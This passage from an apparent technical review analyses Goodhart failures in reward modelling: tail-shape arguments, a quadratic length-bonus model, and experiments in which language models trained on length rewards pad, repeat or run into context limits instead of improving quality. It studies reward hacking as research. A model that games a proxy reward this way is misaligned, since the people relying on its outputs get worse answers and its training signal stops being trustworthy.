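In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The Pythia scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail.

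Samples of this size give no information about responses rarer than about one in 16,000, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary text, but Llama had almost no chance of producing it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Catastrophic Goodhart requires far larger rewards at far lower KL divergence.

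These results concern the reward U, and a light-tailed reward only suggests light-tailed error, because X and V could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out. Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Another limitation is that they could not search all possible sequences.

Later evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models still often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a policy to attack a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2, by searching for any token sequence with a high reward, including nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the resulting rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The attacked model's reward kept rising, while a separate reward model's score for the same text rose and then fell. So a reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text can still give extreme scores to optimized outputs.

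Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated tail shapes for 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each and found that the shapes varied widely. Their numbers are not comparable, because they rescale rewards to between 0 and 1 and use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum.

If reward models are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depended on quality. They also say that the OpenAI reward models in that study may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

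### Weak and strong Goodhart

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two outcomes of optimizing a proxy too far. In weak Goodhart, further optimization is useless for the goal, and the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options goes to zero. In strong Goodhart, further optimization is harmful, and that correlation becomes negative.

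They work through several distributions, mostly with independent error. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the goal rises to a plateau, which is weak Goodhart. When the error follows a power law, the goal rises and then falls back to its original average, which is strong Goodhart. If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation among top options approaches 1, so a heavy-tailed bonus does no lasting damage if quality has an even heavier tail. For log-normal error, the goal rises, falls and rises again in their numerical results, though they warn that these calculations may be unreliable. The second rise cannot last, because Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 5 covers this case and shows that the goal returns to its starting average.

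When the error depends on the goal, the goal can end up below its starting point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the average goal falls to minus infinity, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal. This happens because the worst outcomes have the heaviest error tails, so the highest proxy scores come from them.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give a simpler example. The goal is exponentially distributed, with mean 1 and minimum 0, and the error tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. Taken alone, the error follows a power law, exceeding x with probability (η/x)ᵏ, where η is its smallest value. Among responses whose error exceeds x, the average goal is also (η/x)ᵏ. When x is ten times η, this average is 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.001 for k = 3. Strong selection on the proxy drives the goal to zero at the same rate, so here a lighter tail (larger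 k) does more damage. The outcome therefore depends on which responses have the large errors as well as on the error's tail.

The two papers use "strong" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi use it only when the goal falls to its minimum. They call independent heavy-tailed error weak Goodhart because the goal only returns to its starting average.

### Why the collapse still counts as regressional

Kwa and colleagues treat catastrophic Goodhart with independent error as a regressional failure, even though it can cancel the entire gain. In the length example, extremely long responses are as good on average as short ones, so the relation between V and b still holds at the extremes, whereas in an extremal failure it would break down. The gold score falls because selection switches from favoring both quality and length to favoring length almost alone.

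A rise followed by a fall in the gold score is therefore not enough to identify an extremal failure, and the size of the fall is more informative. If the error is independent, a better response is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one, so selection on U cannot push the average gold score below that of the base policy. A lasting drop below that level means the bias and quality are related. Researchers who record b can also check directly whether the longest responses are worse than average or just average.

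## A length bonus when very long answers are worse: an exact model of the extremal case

A bonus can push the gold score below its starting level if quality depends on length along a curve. Suppose that longer answers are better up to a point, because they explain more, and worse beyond it, because they ramble. The simplest such curve is a parabola:

V = Q − c(L − L₀)²

Here L is the length of the answer, L₀ is the best length, and c sets how quickly quality drops on either side of it. Q is the part of quality that has nothing to do with length. The researcher now adds a bonus for length, so the composite proxy is

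U = Q − c(L − L₀)² + λL

Without a KL penalty, the optimizer lengthens answers until the gold score falls as fast as the bonus rises. Per unit of length, the gold score falls at a rate of 2c(L − L₀) and the bonus rises at a rate of λ, so the two rates are equal at L = L₀ + λ/(2c). The answers are then too long by λ/(2c), and the gold score is c · (λ/(2c))², or λ²/(4c), below its maximum. Doubling the bonus weight therefore quadruples the loss in gold score. The loss is also larger when c is small, because a flatter gold curve lets answers grow further past L₀.

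### The path from too short to too long

Let L be an answer's length, measured in standard deviations from the base policy's average, so that L has a standard normal distribution before optimization. Take L₀ = 1, c = 0.5 and λ = 2. If the base policy's answers average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, the best length is 400 tokens and the unpenalized optimum is 600.

With a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy multiplies the original bell curve of lengths by a second one centered on L = 3. The product is a bell curve with mean 3/(1 + τ) and variance τ/(1 + τ). The length part of the gold score has an expected value of −½ times the sum of this variance and the squared distance between the mean and the best length.

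| Optimization strength, 1/τ | Mean length | KL divergence (nats) | Length part of gold | Length part plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.64 | 1.17 | 0.7 | −0.32 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.2 | −0.67 | 3.33 |
| 3.5 | 2.33 | 3.1 | −1.00 | 3.67 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 4.5 | −1.54 | 3.92 |
| No penalty | 3.00 | no limit | −2.00 | 4.00 |

The length part of gold peaks at 1/τ = 0.64, slightly after the average answer reaches the best length. The peak comes later because stronger optimization also narrows the spread of lengths, which at first raises gold by more than the extra overshoot lowers it. The proxy rises throughout, but the gain in gold is gone at 1/τ = 3.5, and after that the answers are worse than the base policy's.

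*Embedded Agency* warns that weak optimization may not reveal an extremal failure. In this example, weak optimization even makes the bonus look useful. At 1/τ = 0.64, training on the gold score alone would bring its length part only to −0.49. Adding the bonus does better because the base policy's answers are too short and the bonus speeds up the correction. The bonus helps in this way whenever 1/τ is below 1, but it does so by moving the policy further. At the same KL divergence of 0.7 nats, optimizing the gold score alone would bring the length part to −0.12.

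### When the total gold score falls

The table leaves out Q, which optimization also improves. If Q is independent of length and normally distributed, it rises by Var(Q)/τ. The length part never falls faster than about 0.30 per unit of 1/τ, so if Var(Q) is above 0.30, the total gold score keeps rising as optimization gets stronger, even though the answers become too long. If Var(Q) is 0.1, the total rises until 1/τ = 0.73, falls until about 5.4, and then rises again as the length part levels off.

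The total gold score follows a simple rise and fall only if the other gains run out. Suppose that Q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the base policy is right half the time, whatever the length of the answer. The total gold score then starts at −0.5 and peaks at 0.36, near 1/τ = 0.89. Beyond that, too few wrong answers are left to eliminate, and the score declines toward −1, where every answer is right but too long.

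A general rule explains these cases. As 1/τ increases, the average gold score under the best policy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between V and U among that policy's own responses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves the matching condition for soft best-of-n, which picks among n responses at random but favors high scores: at the peak, the covariance between the true reward and the proxy's percentile is zero. For a composite proxy, the covariance is

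Var(V) + λ · Cov(V, b)

The first term cannot be negative, so the gold score falls only if, among the optimized policy's current outputs, longer responses are worse by enough to outweigh the remaining variation in quality. A researcher can estimate both terms from samples at any point in training.

### How the place of the error changes the curve

The starting point matters as much as the bonus. If c = 0.5 and λ = 2 stay the same but the best length moves to L₀ = −1, most of the base policy's answers are already too long. The length part of the gold score again starts at −1 and ends at −2, but now it falls throughout.

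*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an exact example with five possible outputs, whose true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The base policy produces the first output half the time and the last two only 4% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates the two rare outputs. Under best-of-n with this proxy, the true reward rises to 0.68 at n = 8, then falls below its starting value before n = 100 and approaches 0.1. Under a KL penalty, it peaks at about 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest optimization setting, 1/τ = 20.

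A second proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The true reward then falls from the start, dropping to 0.18 with best-of-2. This proxy's error is visible in a small sample from the base policy, while the first proxy's error is visible only in outputs that the base policy rarely produces.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* includes a similar test with real text. The experimenters scored 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt using a proxy they had deliberately miscalibrated, so that at the top of its range a higher score meant lower true quality. Even with the error confined to the top 5%, a well-chosen selection strength gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n, starting at around n = 50.

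### Three limits on the damage

Exact optimization of U can do only limited harm because U contains the whole gold score. This is true for any gold score and any bias term, not just for the parabola.

**A bounded bonus has a bounded cost.** Suppose that b lies between 0 and 1 and there is no KL penalty. Let y be the response with the highest U and z the one with the highest V. Since U(y) is at least U(z),

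V(y) ≥ V(z) − λ · [b(y) − b(z)] ≥ V(z) − λ

The chosen response is therefore at most λ worse than the best one. The same argument applies to each pool of n responses, so best-of-n on U loses at most λ compared with best-of-n on V. The loss can be almost λ, for example if the best response earns no bonus and a response almost λ worse earns the full bonus.

With a KL penalty, the bound applies to the gold score minus the penalty, and the gold score itself can fall by more than the bound. Suppose a good answer scores 1, a poor answer scores 0 but gets the full bonus, and the base policy produces the good answer about once in 3.3 million samples. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, optimizing the gold score alone would make the good answer 99.3% likely. Adding the bonus makes it 0.7% likely, so the average gold score is lower by almost twice λ.

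Wahi derives a different bound that holds for any policy, optimal or not. If a proxy's error lies within a range of width M, the average error can grow by at most M · √(KL/2). For a bonus between 0 and λ, M equals λ. At a KL of 0.5 nats, the average bonus can therefore rise by at most λ/2. From 2 nats on, the bound is uninformative because it is at least λ, and the bonus can't rise by more than that anyway. The bound limits the gap between proxy and gold, but does not guarantee that gold improves.

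**No equally distant policy with the same average bonus has more gold.** A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that any policy π falls short of the best penalized score by exactly τ times the KL divergence from π to the best policy π\*. If π and π\* have the same average b and the same divergence from the base policy, their bonus and penalty terms cancel. The whole shortfall is then in the gold score:

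average V under π\* − average V under π = τ · KL(π ‖ π\*)

This difference is never negative. In the table's example, a policy with a mean length of 2 and a KL divergence of 2.2 nats can achieve a gold score of at most −0.67. If a real training run reaches the same length and divergence with a lower gold score, the extra loss comes from imperfect training, not the bonus.

**Stronger optimization does not weaken the gold term.** The best policy multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(ΔU/τ), where ΔU is their difference in U. A smaller τ magnifies the differences in gold and in bonus by the same factor, so the bonus's weight relative to gold stays at λ. In the example, going from L = 3 to L = 4 adds 2 points of bonus but loses 2.5 points of gold. Optimization therefore lowers the odds of the longer answer relative to the shorter one at every τ, by a factor of about 150 at τ = 0.1.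 Optimization stops favoring longer answers at L = 3 because the gold score still includes the harm from extra length.

### A reward model that never saw overlong answers

A learned reward model may not penalize very long answers as gold does. In the example, 84% of the base policy's answers are shorter than the best length, and in a random pair, the longer answer has the better length score 92% of the time. Only one answer in 44 is longer than L = 2, and one in 741 is longer than L = 3. A straight line fitted to the length part of gold would have a slope of 1 and explain two thirds of the variation.

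This is the form of extremal Goodhart in which a simplification fits only the observed range. Manheim and Garrabrant call it model insufficiency.

Suppose that the reward model measures Q perfectly but has learned the straight line for length, so that its score is Q + L. The best KL-penalized policy now shifts the bell curve of lengths to the right by 1/τ, without narrowing it and without stopping:

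| Optimization strength, 1/τ | Length part of gold, known bonus | Length part of gold, learned line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
| 3.5 | −1.00 | −3.63 |
| 10 | −1.54 | −41.00 |
| No penalty | −2.00 | no limit |

Here improvements in Q do not prevent a fall. If Q is normal, the gain from Q grows in proportion to 1/τ, while the loss from length grows in proportion to 1/τ². The learned line gives length half the weight that the known bonus does, but it causes far more damage because its score does not penalize rambling.

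In the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the proxy covers only some of them. If the optimizer settles on a final state, it has driven every omitted attribute to its minimum. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing any such proxy eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

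The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with each value at 5. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises the total at first but later lowers it, ending at 14.1 with diversity and well-being at zero. If the designers instead optimized the full total plus a revenue bonus, so that revenue counted twice, the total would still reach 18.9. This is a composite proxy with λ = 1.

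Neth has objected to this model because a proxy can be dangerous even if it leaves nothing out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a railroad junction with four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which causes a crash. A proxy can agree with these values on the first three settings but rate the crash at 1.0, which makes the crash its top-rated setting. They prove that if people consider no state perfect, a proxy can lead to the worst outcome by misjudging a single state. But the misjudgment has to be large. A known bonus with λ = 0.1 could never make the crash the preferred setting, because it can lower the value of the chosen setting by at most 0.1.

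Unbounded loss also requires the reward model to extend a trend beyond its data. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the quality of each response is an independent random draw, so a response that appears in no comparison is average in expectation. Choosing such responses therefore does as well, on average, as the base policy. If every response is relevant to every prompt, their scaling law implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would justify only about twice the KL divergence.

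### How Gao and colleagues use length

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two different failures. In the extremal example, the proxy keeps giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping, because longer answers were always better in its training data. They also report that, in other experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Experiments are needed to show whether gold scores actually start to fall as answers get longer.

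They hold extremal failure mostly responsible for β, the coefficient that bends their gold curve downward, and they expect it to cause an unbounded loss in the limit. They compare this with the result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The straight-line reward model supports their view of β. Its length score costs m²/2 nats for a shift of m in mean length, so in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the length part of gold is

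d · (2√2 · cL₀ − 2c · d)

This is the formula d(α − βd) that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. The coefficient β equals 2c, so it depends only on how sharply quality curves with length and would be zero if the straight line were correct everywhere. In the example, α is 1.41 and β is 1.

The match has limits. The derivation uses the best KL-penalized policy, whereas the reinforcement learning runs by Gao and colleagues followed a different curve. Best-of-n on length alone gives a similar shape but not an exact parabola. The gold score peaks at n = 5 and returns to its starting value around n = 60. Heavy-tailed independent error can also make the gold score rise and then fall, though not below its starting level. The unbounded loss is an extrapolation from the fitted curves, which Gao and colleagues checked up to about 10 nats for best-of-n.

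In Gao and colleagues' causal example, length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model trained on such answers may learn to reward length itself, and optimizing against that model then produces longer answers that are no better. They expect this to look much like regressional failure in their experiments.

For best-of-n, the example overstates the problem, because selection does not intervene on length. Manheim and Garrabrant note that under selection, a mistaken causal model can still worsen regressional failure or cause extremal failure. They compare an overlooked shared cause to extremal failure when selection holds that cause fixed, but best-of-n does not hold informativeness fixed. The longest of n ordinary answers is still more informative than average, so quality rises along the same straight line as in the independent-noise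 case. Padding becomes a separate danger when training makes wordy, uninformative answers much more common than they were under the base policy. Researchers can tell the two failures apart by padding an answer without adding information and scoring it again. If length is only a by-product of informativeness, the gold score stays the same. If overlong answers are worse in themselves, the score falls once padding pushes the answer past the best length.

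## Rewarding length alone and watching a separate measure of quality

Removing the gold score from the composite proxy leaves only the bonus, U = λb. A researcher can train on this reward and track the gold score separately to see how quality depends on length. As optimization gets stronger, the gold score of the best KL-penalized policy rises while the longer responses among its current outputs are better, and falls once they are worse. If length were unrelated to quality, the gold score would stay flat, no matter how heavy the tail of the length distribution.

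This reward doesn't include the gold score, so the bounds on the damage from a known bonus don't apply. In the quadratic model, it would keep increasing length indefinitely.

### One point per hundred words

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained 7-billion-parameter language models using PPO, with a KL penalty and a reward equal to the number of words divided by 100. They trained for up to 5,000 steps, once on prompts from the dialogue dataset Anthropic-HH and once on instructions from AlpacaFarm. Every 500 steps, they measured the gold score by using StarlingRM-34B, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, to score the policy's answers to 805 separate prompts.

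In both runs, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept rising.

Kim and Seo then multiplied the length reward by other terms, one at a time. The first was the share of an answer's three-word sequences that are distinct. The product is almost exactly the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by 100, so repeating a paragraph adds nothing to the reward. The second was the similarity between question and answer, measured by a text-retrieval model. Finally, for questions with a narrow range of acceptable answers, such as how many films a series has, they replaced length and similarity to the question with similarity to a reference answer.

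The rank correlations in the table compare the reward with the gold score across the checkpoints of a run. A value of 1 means the gold score rose whenever the reward did. The last three columns describe answers from the Anthropic-HH policies, and GPT-4 judged which sentences were relevant.

| Reward | Rank correlation, Anthropic-HH | Rank correlation, AlpacaFarm | Average tokens | Repetition score | Relevant sentences |
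|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no reward | – | – | 126 | 0.05 | 85.9% |
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 | 351 | 0.32 | 76.5% |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 | 285 | 0.17 | 81.6% |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 | 305 | 0.13 | 84.8% |
| Same, with narrow questions separate | 0.99 | 0.97 | 243 | 0.09 | 85.1% |

A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of a change. When the reward included the repetition term, the gold score still fell eventually, but much less than with length alone. Rewarding relevance alone failed in much the same way as rewarding length alone.

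Because these rewards multiply their terms, an extra word earns less if the answer as a whole has drifted off topic. In a sum of the form V + λb, the word would earn the same bonus whether or not the answer was on topic. When Kim and Seo added the terms of the last reward instead of multiplying them, answers on AlpacaFarm grew from 165 to 199 tokens and became more repetitive, and the win rate fell slightly.

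### An earlier result in favor of length

A year earlier, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, had found that a length-only reward worked almost as well as a learned reward model. They also used 7-billion-parameter models and PPO, but their reward had a target length L:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

It is highest at the target and drops to zero at twice the target. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT (long answers to general questions), 120 for RLCD (dialogue) and 250 for Stack (technical questions). A simulated panel of annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared each policy's answers with the base policy's. Each cell gives the average number of tokens and the win rate:

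| Policy | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 100, 50% | 59, 50% | 203, 50% |
| PPO on a learned reward | 230, 58% | 94, 63% | 257, 58% |
| PPO on length | 118, 56% | 98, 64% | 252, 59% |
| PPO on length, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 163, 51% | 248, 58% |
| Longest of 8 base answers | 141, 48% | 117, 52% | 249, 57% |

The last row shows best-of-n with length as the only reward, at a KL divergence of about 1.2 nats. It won 57% of comparisons on Stack, but its win rates on WebGPT and RLCD were not significantly different from 50%. So on those two datasets, the annotators had no clear preference for the longest of several ordinary answers to the same question. Training on length produced shorter answers than best-of-n did on both datasets, but those answers won more often, so training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL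 penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the model made its answers longer through more descriptive writing. Without the penalty, the answers on these two datasets were much longer and the win rates fell back toward 50%.

### Why both results can hold

Kim and Seo attribute the conflict to training length. Singhal and colleagues usually trained for 150 to 200 steps and never for more than 400, so their runs would have ended while the gold score was still rising. But steps are a rough measure, because Singhal and colleagues used 64 responses per step, while Kim and Seo's settings imply between 8 and 32. Singhal and colleagues' 200-step runs therefore used 12,800 responses, and Kim and Seo's gold score peaked after somewhere between 8,000 and 48,000. The earlier runs may have stopped near the peak rather than far short of it.

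The change in length shows the difference more clearly. Kim and Seo's length-only policy produced answers 2.8 times as long as the base policy's. In the three runs by Singhal and colleagues, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.7. Singhal and colleagues' reward did not favor answers longer than the target, and on WebGPT the target was also the maximum length during training. They chose targets that lengthened answers without making them too long, so the reward already included a judgment about how much length was useful.

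Singhal and colleagues warn that their simulated annotators may also have favored length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) shows how strong this preference can be in a widely used test where a language model compares answers. The same GPT-4 model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After a statistical correction for length, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. But such a bias cannot account for Singhal and colleagues' whole result, because answers from training on length beat the base policy more often than answers from selection did, even though the selected answers were longer.

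Kim and Seo's results show that a policy's win rate can hold steady while other measures of quality fall sharply. On AlpacaFarm, the policy they rewarded only for length had a win rate of 24.1% against a fixed competitor, slightly above the base policy's 23.2%. But the share of relevant sentences fell from 88.2% to 64.5%, and the score on a collection of language tasks with reference answers fell from 34.9 to 7.4. The gold model is also an imperfect standard, since training directly on its scores gave a win rate of 44.0% but cut the score on the same language tasks to 17.3.

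### Mathematics without correct answers

A program that checks final answers has no taste for length, which makes mathematics a useful comparison. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models to solve mathematics problems with GRPO without telling them which answers were correct. A response earned one point if its final answer was a valid mathematical expression in the required box. It also received a length score, which depended on x, its length as a fraction of the maximum:

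- up to x = p: 1 − (1 − x/p)²
- beyond x = p: 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))²

With the default p = 0.5, the length score rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, and then falls to −1 at the maximum. A response in the wrong format could not score above zero in total. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, in percent, after training on the same problems with different rewards:

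| Model | Before training | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B variant | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

Xin and colleagues emphasize that training on format and length always reached more than 90% of the accuracy from training on correct answers. That comparison includes the accuracy the models had before training. Counting only the improvement, training on format and length achieved 78% of the gain from training on correct answers for the 72-billion-parameter model and 85% for the Llama variant.

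The last two columns show the effect of adding the length score. Format alone produced most of the improvement, and the length score added between 0.1 and 5.3 points. The evidence that this particular curve helps is weak. When Xin and colleagues replaced it with two straight lines that rise and fall between the same values, the 7-billion-parameter model reached only 51.0%, slightly less than with format alone. They conclude that the exact shape matters little, but the curve's lead over the straight lines is larger than its lead over training on correct answers. One of the three tests also appears to have only 30 problems, and two of those problems account for more than half of the lead over training on correct answers.

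Random rewards can also improve these models. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one of the same tests by 21.4 points with randomly assigned rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. Rewarding format and length raised it by 26.0 points in Xin and colleagues' experiment. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations: a bias from clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can change the policy; test problems in the model's earlier training data; and the strength of the model itself. The paper describes the question as unresolved.

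Xin and colleagues addressed two of these explanations. With clipping off, the 7-billion-parameter model still reached 55.0%. On three tests they consider uncontaminated, it averaged 18.8%, compared with 16.3% after training on correct answers and 5.2% before training. The gains on the Llama variant and Mathstral also make a purely Qwen-specific explanation less likely. Still, a rise in accuracy under a length reward does not prove that length caused it.

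To check whether the models were padding their answers, Xin and colleagues measured the longest repeated passage as a share of each response. Repetition was high at the start, mainly because the untrained model repeated answer boxes. It dropped sharply within 15 training steps and stayed about as low as with correctness rewards. Average repetition can miss occasional padding, and they did find responses that kept restarting the same solution in the same words, which they describe as a possible exploitation of the length reward.

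The penalty for long responses was essential. With p = 1, which removes the penalty, responses quickly approached the maximum length and the system cut them off. With p = 0.1, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy jumped at first and then declined. Accuracy was between 55.4% and 57.4% for values of p from 0.4 to 0.8.

### What reversed when answers grew longer

Only Kim and Seo tracked a separate quality score well past its peak. The score's rise and subsequent fall is the extremal pattern, which heavy-tailed but independent lengths could not have produced.

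The harm probably came largely from how the length-only policy made its answers long, and not simply from exceeding a maximum useful length. The policy trained on length, non-repetition and relevance wrote 305 tokens on average, not far from the length-only policy's 351, but its gold score mostly kept rising. The two policies differed much more in repetition and relevance. The length-only policy lengthened its answers with a kind of text that was rare under the base policy. A single curve of quality against length, like the parabola in the quadratic model, doesn't account for how answers are lengthened. A researcher who fitted such a curve to the base policy's long answers would not have seen the text that training on length eventually produced.

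The relation between length and accuracy also varies with the difficulty of the question. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou et al., 2026) sorted mathematics problems by how often a model solved them. On problems the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy was highest for solutions near the average length of its correct ones, and lower for much shorter or longer solutions. On easier and harder problems, length made little difference. Rewarding length in addition to correctness later produced more cyclic, repetitive reasoning.

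The turning point can also depend on how quality is measured. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many policies that differed mainly in how strongly their training discouraged length. The accuracy of single responses often rose with average length, peaked, and then leveled off or fell. One 4-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% of problems on a competition test when its responses averaged about 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5% without a length penalty, when they averaged more than 12,000. However, the policy's most frequent answer to each problem continued to become more accurate as length increased, although long responses scattered more widely around it. A gold score based on the most frequent answer would therefore keep rising at lengths where one based on single responses had leveled off or fallen.

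## Correct answers plus a length bonus in training for mathematics

For mathematics problems with known answers, the gold score can simply be whether the final answer is right. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, added a length bonus to such a score:

reward = correctness + length / maximum length

The reward is a composite proxy with λ = 1. It adds a correctness score, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, to a bias term, which is the response's length as a share of the maximum. The maximum is the size of the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once. Right and wrong answers both earn the length bonus. Chen and colleagues tried it because models trained on correctness often write longer responses as they improve, and rewarding length might have sped up that improvement.

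### Longer responses, fewer of them finished

The experiment is one of a series on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that had already learned from worked solutions. Chen and colleagues don't specify which model they used for this experiment. Their training set had 90,000 problems with checkable answers, after they removed those that a 7-billion-parameter model never solved or solved too easily. During training they tracked accuracy on the training problems, average response length, and the share of responses that the model completed within the length limit.

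The bonus lengthened responses more than any other method Chen and colleagues tried, but it reduced accuracy and the share of responses that were completed. Two other methods lengthened responses without adding anything to the reward. One trained only on problems where the right responses were longer on average than the wrong ones. The other trained only on a problem's longest right response and its shortest wrong one, provided the right one was longer. Both also reduced accuracy, so the damage does not require an added reward term. Chen and colleagues conclude that longer responses result from better reasoning rather than cause it.

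Xin and colleagues tried the same reward while designing their own length score. Response length rose quickly, and by step 54 the length limit was cutting off 52.9% of responses. Accuracy fell sharply. A response cut off mid-solution usually has no final answer, so at most about 47% of responses could have been right at that step.

Wrong responses were already longer before any such training. On a standard set of competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues tested wrote an average of 3,792 tokens when it was right and 10,485 when it was wrong. Hard problems lead to both long responses and mistakes, which may explain much of this difference, so the difference doesn't show that lengthening the response to a given problem makes it worse.

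### Why accuracy can fall although a right answer always scores higher

A correct answer earns a reward between 1 and 2, and a wrong one earns between −1 and 0, so best-of-n on this reward would pick a correct response whenever the pool contained one.

The best KL-penalized policy would not lose accuracy either. Its gold score rises as long as V and U have a positive covariance. For a problem that the policy solves with probability p, this covariance is

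2p(1 − p) · (2 − d)

Here d is the average length of wrong responses minus that of right ones, as a share of the maximum length. Since d cannot exceed 1, the covariance is positive unless the policy always or never solves the problem. Optimizing this sum exactly would therefore raise accuracy, even if wrong responses were much longer.

Real training doesn't reweight individual responses so precisely. It changes habits that affect many responses at once, and writing more is much easier to learn than being right more often. Suppose that a policy is right with probability p and uses a share x of the maximum length. Its average reward is

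2p − 1 + x

Lengthening every response by 10% of the maximum adds 0.1 to the average reward, while each percentage point of lost accuracy subtracts 0.02. The change therefore raises the reward as long as accuracy drops by less than 5 percentage points. Going from a quarter of the maximum length to three quarters would offset a loss of up to 25 points. Chen and colleagues call their result reward hacking, but the summed reward explicitly allows trading accuracy for length.

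The training algorithm can make the trade even more favorable to length. Xin and colleagues used GRPO with eight responses per problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the eight responses are right and all eight have the same length, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all eight are wrong, and four use 30% of the maximum length while the other four use 31%, the longer ones get +1 and the shorter ones −1. A difference of 1% of the maximum length then has as much influence as the difference between right and wrong.

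Groups in which the responses are all right or all wrong are common. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight responses are wrong in 66% of groups. If it solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight are right in 43% of groups. The model would learn nothing from these groups with a pure correctness reward, but with the bonus it learns to write more.

### What a cut-off response earns

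Chen and colleagues don't state how their length reward scored responses that reached the length limit. Under their general rules, a response without a final answer in the required box earned no more than a wrong one. They separately tested leaving cut-off responses out of training and found that this had little effect on length.

If a cut-off response counts as wrong and keeps its bonus, it earns −1 + 1 = 0. That is more than any finished wrong answer can earn. Finishing earns 2p − 1 + x on average, so running into the limit pays better whenever

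p < (1 − x)/2

If a response would otherwise use a quarter of the maximum length, the model earns more by never finishing on problems it solves less than 37.5% of the time. In their other runs, Xin and colleagues scored correctness as 1 or 0 instead of 1 or −1. If they also did so here, a cut-off response earned 1 and the threshold was 75%, which could help explain why more than half of their responses reached the limit so soon.

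The context limit makes this partly an extremal failure. Additional text may help or do only modest harm until the response reaches the limit, where accuracy drops to almost nothing and the length bonus is largest. This resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's wind gauge example.

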